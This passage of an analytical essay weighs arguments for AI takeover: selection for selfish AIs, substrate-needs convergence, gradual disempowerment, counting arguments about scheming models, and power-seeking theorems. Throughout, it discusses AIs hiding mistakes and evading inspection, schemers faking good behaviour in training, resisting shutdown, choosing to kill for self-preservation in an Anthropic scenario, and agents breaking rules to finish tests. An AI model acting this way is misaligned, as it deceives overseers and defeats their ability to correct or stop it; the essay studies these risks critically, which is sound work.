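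The trait may also keep reappearing. If one in a thousand honest agents starts hiding its mistakes in each generation, and inspectors remove 10% of the agents that do, the trait will level off at about 1.8% of the population instead of disappearing. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a few bad agents can do.

Hendrycks's strongest point is that inspection also selects for whatever escapes inspection. When American regulators tested car exhausts, Volkswagen fitted software that recognised the test and cut emissions only during it. If a few agents hide their mistakes so well that inspectors catch only 2% of them, the ratio of these agents to honest ones grows by 2.9% per generation. Even if they begin as one in 10,000, they will make up half the population after about 320 generations. The inspectors can prevent this only by improving their methods in time.

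How much time that gives them depends on the length of a generation. If companies replace their models three times a year, 320 generations take more than a century. Hendrycks expects that AIs will eventually redesign themselves so quickly that several generations pass within minutes. That could overwhelm human inspectors, although automated ones might keep pace. He writes that his argument makes the risk from AI "a question of degree", but nobody has measured that degree, and he doesn't estimate the advantage of selfish traits, the removal rate or the length of a generation.

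### Whether selection favours selfish machines

Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He says this often applies to an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless. By that standard, the power looms that put weavers out of work in the nineteenth century were selfish too, but they didn't take control of England. Hendrycks's argument for AI takeover therefore also depends on his further claim that AIs, unlike looms, can make plans and resist people who try to stop them.

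Domesticated animals are a harder test of this reasoning. People have made many of them tamer by choosing which ones breed. Yet the animals vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of young, so the same reasoning seems to predict that they will become increasingly good at serving themselves. Breeding can also produce friendliness quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from the least fearful and aggressive animals in each generation. After ten generations 18% of the cubs were eager for human company, and after twenty generations 35% were. The foxes came from fur farms and may already have been fairly used to people, so the change was perhaps less sudden than it sounds.

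This also answers part of what Hendrycks says about kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the one that gets help and *c* is the cost to the helper. AIs aren't related to us, so he sees no reason for them to evolve any kindness towards people. But sheepdogs aren't our relatives either. They help people because helpful dogs got food and mates.

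Hendrycks replies with the good point that a company under competitive pressure can't choose as freely as a breeder, because it has to stay in business. He therefore counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, even though people make the decisions. He adds that anyone who calls this force negligible must show that AIs will change slowly, come in few kinds and face little competition. That is fair, but strong selection can also favor good traits. Customers want AI that does what they ask, and regulators can change what sells, as Hendrycks himself says of cars. The danger is greatest for traits that customers can't see or that hurt people other than the customer.

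Dogs and domesticated foxes also depend on people in a way that AI may not. Even some domesticated animals, such as pigs, can do well in the wild. If AIs came to control their own copying, people would no longer choose which ones to copy, as breeders choose which animals to breed, and the comparison with domestication would no longer be reassuring.

Corporations are another mixed case. They compete, they copy one another's methods, and a company that cheats can often beat one that doesn't. The same reasoning suggests that ruthless companies should rule the world by now. The British East India Company came close in India. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of the region and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. But after a rebellion in 1857, Parliament took its territory away. Companies have fewer soldiers than governments, and they depend on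 employees who can quit, talk to reporters or go to prison. A company run entirely by AIs would have far fewer of these weak points.

There is some evidence that competition has already made AI harder to control. Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules its programmers could read, with modern systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands. Developers gave up readable rules because the newer methods work better. But a system that is hard to understand can still do what people want, so this is better evidence of weaker oversight than of selfishness.

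Even selfish AIs might not combine against humanity. A reader of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might likewise ally with some people against others. Another reader replies that if none of the AIs cared about people, the result for us might be much the same as if they had united. Rival empires fought one another for centuries, which did little to help the peoples whose land they fought over.

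### Machines with needs of their own

Substrate-needs convergence applies selection inside a superintelligence. It treats the AI as a changing population of chips, programs, robots and factories, all of which need repair and replacement. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a sympathetic summary, sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. No system can sense, predict or control everything it affects.
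2. Machinery that repairs and modifies itself will therefore change in ways it didn't foresee, and some changes will happen to help certain parts last longer or multiply.
3. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
4. The control needed to stop this is greater than the control that any system could possibly have.
5. Machines thrive in conditions that kill living things, so as the growing parts take over, biological life dies out.

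According to this argument, even an AI that wanted to protect people would fail, much as a person who wants to live can still die of cancer. Landry has estimated that ecological ruin would take less than 500 years, because machines reproduce faster than animals and would begin with ready-made parts.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step, as defenders and critics agree. The summary says that proving this step is beyond its scope, and claims only that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked to see the proof, Ellen answered that it used an unfamiliar kind of analysis and that people first had to take the time to understand the argument's general shape. That answer isn't absurd, since new mathematics can be very hard to follow, but the proof can't make anyone else certain until other people have checked it.

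The summary supports the step by comparing the world to three bodies in space that pull on one another. Even the smallest error in measuring them grows until any forecast of their paths is useless. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but people can often control systems they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where small errors in its path keep growing. Engineers hold it there by measuring the errors and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks, without needing to know where it would drift in ten years. This works only if they notice each error while it is small and the telescope still has fuel.

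Cancer, which the summary mentions, is a useful test because selection operates inside the body. A person has about 30 trillion cells. Any of them can mutate, and one that divides faster than its neighbours will leave more descendants. Yet cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, mostly among older people. If small advantages always defeated control, no large animal could live for long. A bigger system can evidently have better control, since elephants have many times as many cells as people but seem to die of cancer less often. This may be partly because they have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing.

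Animals have another protection, which matters more over long periods. Each animal starts as a single cell, so a parent's tumours almost never pass to its young. This has helped animals survive cancer for more than half a billion years, though every individual still dies. An AI could do something similar by regularly replacing its programs with copies of a protected original and checking mathematically that the copies hadn't changed.

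Ellen replies that such checks can find a corrupted file but can't find every harmful effect that a worldwide network of factories has on its surroundings. That is true of any industry, but the summary gives a good reason to worry more about this one, which is that machines, unlike people, don't have to breathe the air they pollute. Still, a machine that wanted to protect people would have a reason to monitor the air. A commenter under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* expects a superintelligence to find control easier than we do, because designing such protections depends on intelligence. The theory's defenders need to show that the harm will always grow faster than the ability to detect and repair it. So far they have given reasons to fear this but haven't measured it.

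### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and that workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies do well by serving them, whether or not anyone at those companies cares about their customers.

If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, this circle breaks. Each company gains by replacing its workers, and companies that refuse lose business to those that do. Young people stop training for work they expect to disappear, which makes employers even more dependent on AI. As wages shrink, consumers have less to spend, and companies increasingly sell to one another and to AI systems. Governments might correct this, but a government that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less,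 and those companies have more money to influence it.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to get food. Either might count as AI takeover, though an odd kind, because people would have agreed to almost every step without anyone wanting the result.

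Pensioners are an obvious counterexample to the idea that institutions neglect people whose work they don't need. Most retired people do no paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote, own property and have children who pay taxes. Defenders of the idea reply that pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers, soldiers and police, and that there is no known example of a state that needed none of them.

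Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Equatorial Guinea discovered large amounts of oil in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries in Africa per person. Its president, who had seized power in 1979, stayed in office, and much of the population stayed poor. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits but only limited political power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It has remained one and has saved much of the money in a public fund. These cases suggest that governments can become less responsive to people they don't need, but that strong institutions can prevent this if they are already in place.

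*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption weakens any forecast with a date. It matters less to the claim that disempowerment will happen eventually, because a pause of ten or twenty years would only delay the process if AI later replaced most workers. A permanent limit on what AI can do, or a law that kept certain jobs and decisions for people, would be a better answer to that claim.

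We can at least check the argument against evidence. A large and lasting fall in workers' share of income would support it, especially if governments also became less responsive to voters. By some measures the American share has slipped since about 2000, but the decline began long before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence.

### Whether the same reasoning condemns our descendants

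Most of these arguments assume that if change and competition produce powerful beings with values unlike ours, the future will be terrible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares such beings to our own descendants. Human values have also changed enormously, and Hanson thinks competition, chance and new technology did more to change them than careful reasoning did. Even without AI, our distant descendants may want things that would horrify us. The arguments therefore seem to give us a reason to fear our descendants as well as AI.

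In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson attributes the special fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he makes the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He takes them to argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. That argument would also apply to our descendants, since evolution shaped human minds too and our descendants will certainly live in new conditions.

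Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that humanity can't lose control of its future if it never had that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, slavery and new diseases should follow. He thinks that as long as competition is strong, no generation can choose what comes next.

Garfinkel suggests replacing the fear of "losing control" with clearer ones: that even the most powerful people will have little influence over their own lives, that people will be unusually unhappy with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to start steering its future. Any of these could happen even if every AI did what its users wanted. He compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal in the 1940s for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because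 of politics, not the bomb's design.

Defenders of the original arguments can point to several relevant differences between AIs and future humans. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, doubts that AIs would differ from us only as much as our descendants will. Hanson expects AIs to absorb human values because they will do human jobs, and expects laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this hasty, since a worker can fit in well without sharing the employer's values, and laws may not bind AIs that hold most of the real power. Garfinkel makes the related point that biology pulls human values in certain directions but need not do the same for a machine's.

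Speed is another difference. Hanson has granted that AI may bring faster change. When values shift over a thousand years, each generation has time to adjust to the next, and parents die of old age before their descendants become very strange. If the same shift took ten years, it would happen to people who were still alive. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mocks the idea that because we can't preserve our values forever, we should accept being killed by machines within a decade.

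Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* by asking how sure we are that human descendants would be much less likely to kill earlier generations if culture began to change far faster. History gives some reason for doubt. After new people reached Britain about 4,500 years ago, roughly 90% of the population's ancestry changed within a few centuries. Both groups were human, and the earlier inhabitants fared badly, though disease may explain more of this than violence.

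Carlsmith's other reply is to accept the parallel. Suppose Hanson is right and our descendants, left alone, would create a world we would find worthless even after careful thought. Then we have a reason to steer their values too, rather than to relax about AI. He finds this uncomfortable, because people who try to control the values of future generations have often done great harm. He also notes that the ancient Greeks might have come to agree with us about slavery if we could have explained our reasons, so not every change is a loss. Forethought, a research group, draws nearly the opposite lesson in an essay, arguing that since values will shift dramatically anyway, strange values are "not a unique downside" of handing the future to AI.

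Hanson's objection is therefore weaker under the parallel-case test than it first looks. Nobody knows that our descendants' values won't turn out badly, so the parallel doesn't lead to a known falsehood. It does refute the simpler claim that a new generation with different values will always destroy the old one, because children have long disagreed with their parents and the parents have usually survived.

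### How the four arguments do on the five tests

| Test | Race to build | Selfish AIs | Substrate needs | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel case | Mixed: most states gave up germ weapons, but one cheated | Fails as a certainty: breeders have made animals tamer | Fails as a certainty: animals have survived cancer | Mixed: oil states turned out differently |
| Rate | Progress is fast, but nobody knows how long rivals will keep racing | Nobody has measured the advantage of selfish traits | Only a rough estimate of the time needed | Workers' share of income is measurable, but political influence is harder to measure |
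| Response | Underrates the shared interest in avoiding disaster | Counts countermeasures and doubts them | Rules them all out with an unproved step | Counts them and explains how they could fail |
| Path | Weak while two countries lead, stronger if many can build | Many routes, but all need continued competition | Strong only if the unproved step is true | Fairly strong once AI replaces most workers |
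| Early sign | Present: companies and countries are racing | Partial: some AIs already deceive and evade tests | None yet, because no machinery maintains itself without people | Weak so far |

None of the four arguments shows that takeover is certain. Substrate-needs convergence is the strongest claim and has the least support, though it would deserve much more attention if somebody produced a proof that others could check. The race argument gives good reason to think that someone is likely to build superintelligence if the United States and China don't agree to stop, but no good reason to think they can't agree. Hendrycks has identified a real pressure, but nobody knows how strong it is. Gradual disempowerment does best on the tests, partly because Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the risk is substantial and explain why the usual remedies might fail.

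The four arguments, like the reasons for doom that Yampolskiy adds up, aren't independent. A lasting agreement not to build superintelligence would undercut the race argument and might prevent all the other outcomes too. But if competition is too strong for any such agreement, it will also push companies to cut back on inspection and replace their workers.

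## Arguments from the range of possible goals

Competition may lead someone to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't determine what goals the machine will have. Two arguments about this start from the full range of goals a machine could have. The first is that most possible goals are bad for people, so a superintelligence will probably have a bad one. The second is that power helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence will probably seek power whatever its goal is.

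Both arguments infer what one AI will be like from what most possible AIs would be like. But training makes some kinds of AI far more likely than others, and people disagree about which kinds.

### Counting goals

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, sets out the general form of a counting argument. If something comes from a set with many more Xs than Ys, and nobody has a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that it will have some goal out of a vast range, and only a tiny fraction of those goals are compatible with human survival, so its goal probably won't be.

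In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith develops a more careful version for AIs he calls schemers, which behave well during training so that they can get power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will score well only if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Even a model that wants to cover the Moon in paperclips has a reason to collect coins now, because its developers would change it if it scored badly. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, and if training picked at random among high-scoring models, it would almost always pick a schemer.

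Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he has doubts about it. He notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but nobody concludes that cars are nearly impossible to build. He also imagines Bob, who lives in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If you don't know what Bob likes, that ratio is only weak evidence of where he ate last night, since he may prefer Mexican food.

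He gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. Training could apparently produce a scheming model in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled. It is a reason to take schemers seriously, but not to be certain that they will appear.

### The same count would rule out learning

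In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more networks do that than learn the real pattern.

Suppose, for example, that a network has learned the right answers to all its training questions and now faces ten new yes-or-no questions. It could answer them in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways, all compatible with a perfect score in training, but only one of these gets every new question right. If training picked one at random, the network would get five right on average, and would get nine or ten right only about 1% of the time. With 100 new questions, its chance of getting at least 90 right would be about one in 65 quadrillion. Yet trained networks often answer at least 90% of new questions correctly.

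Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get nearly every sum wrong. The network still learned to add pairs that weren't in its training data. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more wrong answers, but in practice they usually do better.

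The bad networks do exist, though a defender might suspect that the design of neural networks rules them out. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and his colleagues tested this by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Some had settings very close to those of good networks. Ordinary training passes near many such networks but avoids them.

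Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should consider all possibilities equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. One puzzle they cite, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, concerns a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to, say, one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. Both assumptions follow the principle, but they can't both be right. Counting goals raises the same problem. Someone who counts "make paperclips" and "make staples" as two goals but "help people" as one will get a different total from someone who lists every way of helping people separately.

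The parallel meets the standard set by Gaunilo's island because it has the same form as the strict counting argument and a conclusion that everyone knows is false. So we can infer almost nothing about what training will produce just from the fact that bad goals outnumber good ones.

Belrose and Pope also put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much harder to justify. Such a low figure needs evidence that training avoids schemers, and they offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it could succeed. But networks can learn such abrupt changes. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. This doesn't show that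 such behaviour would arise by accident, but it does weaken the case for 0.1%.

### What to count instead

Evan Hubinger, who led that 2024 work, is one of the people Belrose and Pope were answering. He had argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that deception of this kind is the default outcome of machine learning. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, he objected that they had counted the wrong things. Training chooses among settings of the network rather than directly among all possible lists of answers, and many different settings can produce the same answers.

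This changes the result. Suppose a network has 200 on-off settings and must reproduce 100 yes-or-no training answers. A simple rule that gives all the answers might need 30 of the settings. The other 170 can take any value, so 2¹⁷⁰ different networks follow the rule. Memorising the answers one by one takes 100 settings and leaves 100 free, so 2¹⁰⁰ networks do that. The networks that follow the rule outnumber those that memorise by 2⁷⁰ to one, or more than a billion trillion. From this count, we would expect networks to learn rules, which they do.

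So a counting argument can survive the parallel if it counts settings. But it then depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent, and nobody knows enough about real networks to do the calculation. A commenter under the essay asked what counting adds once we weight each possibility by its simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%.

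Another commenter defended the conclusion by distinguishing schemers from networks that have merely memorised their examples. Such a network fails when tested on new examples, but a capable schemer would pass because it would know that passing served its purposes. Almost any long-term goal is therefore compatible with perfect behaviour in training. I think this is the best reply to Belrose and Pope. Their parallel shows that training is good at producing the right answers, but a schemer would give them too. The reply applies only if the model can plan such a deception, and the commenter granted that counting arguments offer negligible evidence about models that can't.

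Training might favour an honest model over a schemer that scores just as well, even if schemer-like goals are far more numerous. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. The halving works only if something in training favours the honest model. Carlsmith thinks something might, because a schemer has to use some of its thinking to decide when to deceive, while an honest model could devote that thinking to the task.

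Evidence about this has to come from experiments. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. The program had at first learned the wrong goal, as pessimists would expect, but after the fix it learned none of the astronomically many other wrong goals it could have learned.

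The researchers could fix the program because they knew which two goals it might confuse. Nobody has shown that training keeps producing harmful goals even when developers look for them and correct the data, or that this gets worse as models become more capable. Near-certainty that superintelligence will be misaligned would require evidence of both. Confidence in the opposite conclusion would require a way to tell an honest model from a schemer that behaves identically, probably by examining its internal workings, and nobody has demonstrated one.

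The argument needs an AI's goal to be a separate part that could hold any content, and Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs have goals of this kind. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes thousands of plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would pick one that the second program misjudged, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would be useless and bad for patients, but it wouldn't be a bid for power, as blackmailing the hospital's managers would be. The example is a good reason not to assume that every measure inside a machine is a goal that the machine pursues. It is less reassuring about agents that companies train to pursue aims over days or weeks, since a system that plans its way around obstacles behaves much more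 like something with a goal.

### Evolution and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an example than on counting. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and in that sense it trained our ancestors to reproduce. But it produced people who like sex, sweet food and the company of children, all of which led to more descendants in the conditions of the time, rather than people who care about spreading their genes. People later invented contraception, which let them enjoy sex without pregnancy. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, although they are richer and healthier than almost any of their ancestors.

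Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar will happen with AI. Developers will reward helpful behaviour, and the model will acquire drives that led to helpful behaviour in training. Once it has new abilities, it will find ways to satisfy those drives without helping anyone. They write that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Barnett and colleagues object that evolution was a far cruder process than AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with the brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to work through a few general instructions for building a brain that would learn the rest. They compare this to designing a learning program and hoping that whatever it learns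 turns out well. AI training instead uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its score and then adjusts all of them.

They think a better comparison is with how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too, so training does produce the intended values. History supports this only in part. Most medieval Christians did condemn lending at interest. But Italian bankers such as the Medici, who knew the rule well, got around it by lending through bills of exchange, which hid the interest in the exchange rate between two currencies.

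Training is more precise than evolution, which makes evolution a poor basis for confident predictions about AI. But precise training can still instil bad behaviour if developers reward it. If people give higher marks to answers that flatter them, gradient descent will efficiently instil flattery, as happened with ChatGPT. Training also controls what a model does in the situations that come up in training, but may not control what it does in new ones. Evolution did not prepare humans for contraception because it was new, and the opportunity to seize power would be new to an AI. Developers, unlike evolution, can anticipate such situations and simulate them in advance, though a clever model may realise that a simulation isn't real.

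Evolution may also have failed less badly than the argument implies. More than eight billion people are alive, most adults still want children, and parents make enormous sacrifices for them. Breeders, who watch for the trait they want, have done better, as Belyaev did when he bred tame foxes. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the gap between what evolution rewarded and what people want grew as people became more capable, and that they fear the same from AI. Evolution is therefore a good illustration of how training can go wrong, but it is only one example, from a process that no one directed, so we can't infer from it how often training by people will go wrong.

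### Why almost any goal calls for power

The second argument would still work even if developers avoided every malicious goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same means. This idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012, is called the instrumental convergence thesis. As Stuart Russell points out, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay in working order. For similar reasons it would benefit from money, information and computing power, and from stopping anyone who tried to change its goal. The path test is meant to identify common causes like this one, which could lead AIs with many different goals to behave in the same way.

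Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of this idea formally in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, suppose an AI must go left or right. If it goes left, it can choose among three end states, A, B and C, and stay there for good. If it goes right, it reaches D, where it is switched off. If the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the left three times out of four. With 99 end states on the left, going left would be best 99% of the time.

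The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. D gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the AI does better by going left and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of problems with this sort of symmetry, at least half of the rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the side with more lasting options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that the share can be higher when one side has several times as many options. In a problem much like this one, the share was at least three quarters.

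Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

(1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the AI could collect from then on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to future reward, and E is an average over the rewards it might have. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3.

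One of their examples is the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one state that never changes, but a player who survives can reach thousands of others. So most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's real score. Turner and colleagues suggest that a real AI of this type would generally stop people from switching it off if it could.

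"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that its theorem is far from a prediction. The theorem describes a perfect decision-maker in a small, fully known world. The paper says it is not yet formally understood when seeking power leads an AI to take power away from others. It also notes that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some arrangements of rewards are much more likely than others.

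That last qualification shows that the theorem is itself a counting argument. In the four-state problem, a designer who wants the AI to accept being switched off on request can try to give D the highest reward. The 18 arrangements that favour going left matter only if training is likely to produce one of them by mistake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this point with the example of an old lady crossing the street. Thorstad would much rather help her than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two options would produce someone who would rather rob her, but this doesn't mean he narrowly escaped being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more arrangements in which he is a villain, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

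Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If there are 97 lasting states in Dreamland and three outside, 97% of arrangements favour Dreamland. Either we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or we should admit that an AI might see all 97 states as much the same.

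A defender should choose the second answer. An AI that wanted to cure cancer would have no use for Dreamland, because it could not cure anyone from there. This answer saves the informal argument about coffee, which depends on what the AI wants to do in the world and not on the number of states. But it also means we need to know something about an AI's goals to work out how it will behave, and the theorem seemed to make that unnecessary.

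### Which kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the thesis that assumes less. He considers an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result. All we know about its goals is that it isn't indifferent to everything, and we have no reason to think it prefers any particular outcome to another. He proves that if one option would leave such an agent able to do everything a second option would, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens its abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

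Staying alive fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict in every case which choice an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to make.

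His proof uses an example with four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it give its favourite outcome a chance of 1/2, leaving each of the rest with 1/6. Which choice gives more power depends on the agent.

| Expected result | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
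| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't predict which choice an agent will make until we know how easily it is satisfied. An agent that is happy with almost anything wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is happy with almost nothing wants a better chance of the best.

Tarsney finds the thesis much more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it could get absolute or near-absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than being able to bring about any outcome it likes. The thesis is much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. A single dominant AI is therefore a more worrying prospect than many AIs with similar abilities, even if all of them have the same goals.

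The appeal of absolute power also depends on what an AI could get without it. Suppose an AI would get 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people, all of it by taking over, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation would get it only 10% of what it wants, an 11% chance is enough. If developers knew what an AI wanted, they could therefore make takeover less attractive by giving it more of that in return for cooperation.

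One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested something else, the rest would defer, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and won't give way, and humanity is unlikely to give way to an AI about humanity's future.

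### From some power to all of it

According to Tarsney, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. If power is defined as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, the thesis that every agent should want it is true by definition and uninteresting. Thorstad reports another of Gallow's arguments, that a rational AI may tend to keep its options open, and disempowering humanity could close some of them by leaving the AI with fewer others to deal with.

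Thorstad thinks that the case for takeover runs together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many agents will therefore seek some power.
3. Many agents will seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first is hard to deny, and the second is plausible. But the case for takeover depends on the third, which doesn't follow from the other two. Thorstad, for example, says that money would help with many of his goals and that he hopes to be paid every month. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

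The third claim requires an AI to be misaligned in a particular way. It would have to care very little about human freedom, or care about something else so much that human freedom hardly counted. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have a goal nobody intended, but it wouldn't enslave humanity to sell more tea. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment. For example, a program that researchers rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. But he sees no good evidence that errors like this will lead to indifference to the fate of humanity, especially in language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong.

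He tried one of Russell's examples on GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that modern models won't misread an instruction as crudely as Russell's machine did, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, broke a rule it understood.

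Those agents also give some support to instrumental convergence, since they broke in only as a means to finish a test. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Such behaviour falls far short of seeking control of the world. But if the thesis is right, one early sign should be AIs overstepping limits to complete ordinary tasks. We do see this, although a weaker theory, that hard tasks sometimes lead AIs to cheat, also predicts it.

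### Ambitious people

People are a parallel case. Almost anything a person might want, from curing malaria to owning a football club, would be easier for someone who ruled the world. If intelligent agents sought total control whenever it would be useful to them, nearly everyone would be trying to get it. But almost nobody is, and most people don't want even local political office. So the argument fails the parallel-case test if it is meant to show that any intelligent agent will try to take over.

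A defender can point out that people have very little chance of success. No one person is strong enough to conquer the world, and most of those who tried to conquer a large part of it needed huge armies and soon died or lost what they had won. People who don't try to seize power may be held back more by the poor odds than by their values. This difference matters because a superintelligence might have an excellent chance of succeeding.

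People who came within reach of absolute power are therefore a better comparison, though a less comforting one. Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life, and Napoleon went from general to emperor in about five years. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms, but admirers still tell that story partly because it is so unusual. People who get that close to power usually had to want it badly, so their record shows how ambitious people behave when they have the chance and is weaker evidence about everyone else. Developers choose which AI systems to put in powerful positions, and they could try to choose ones more like Washington if they can identify them.

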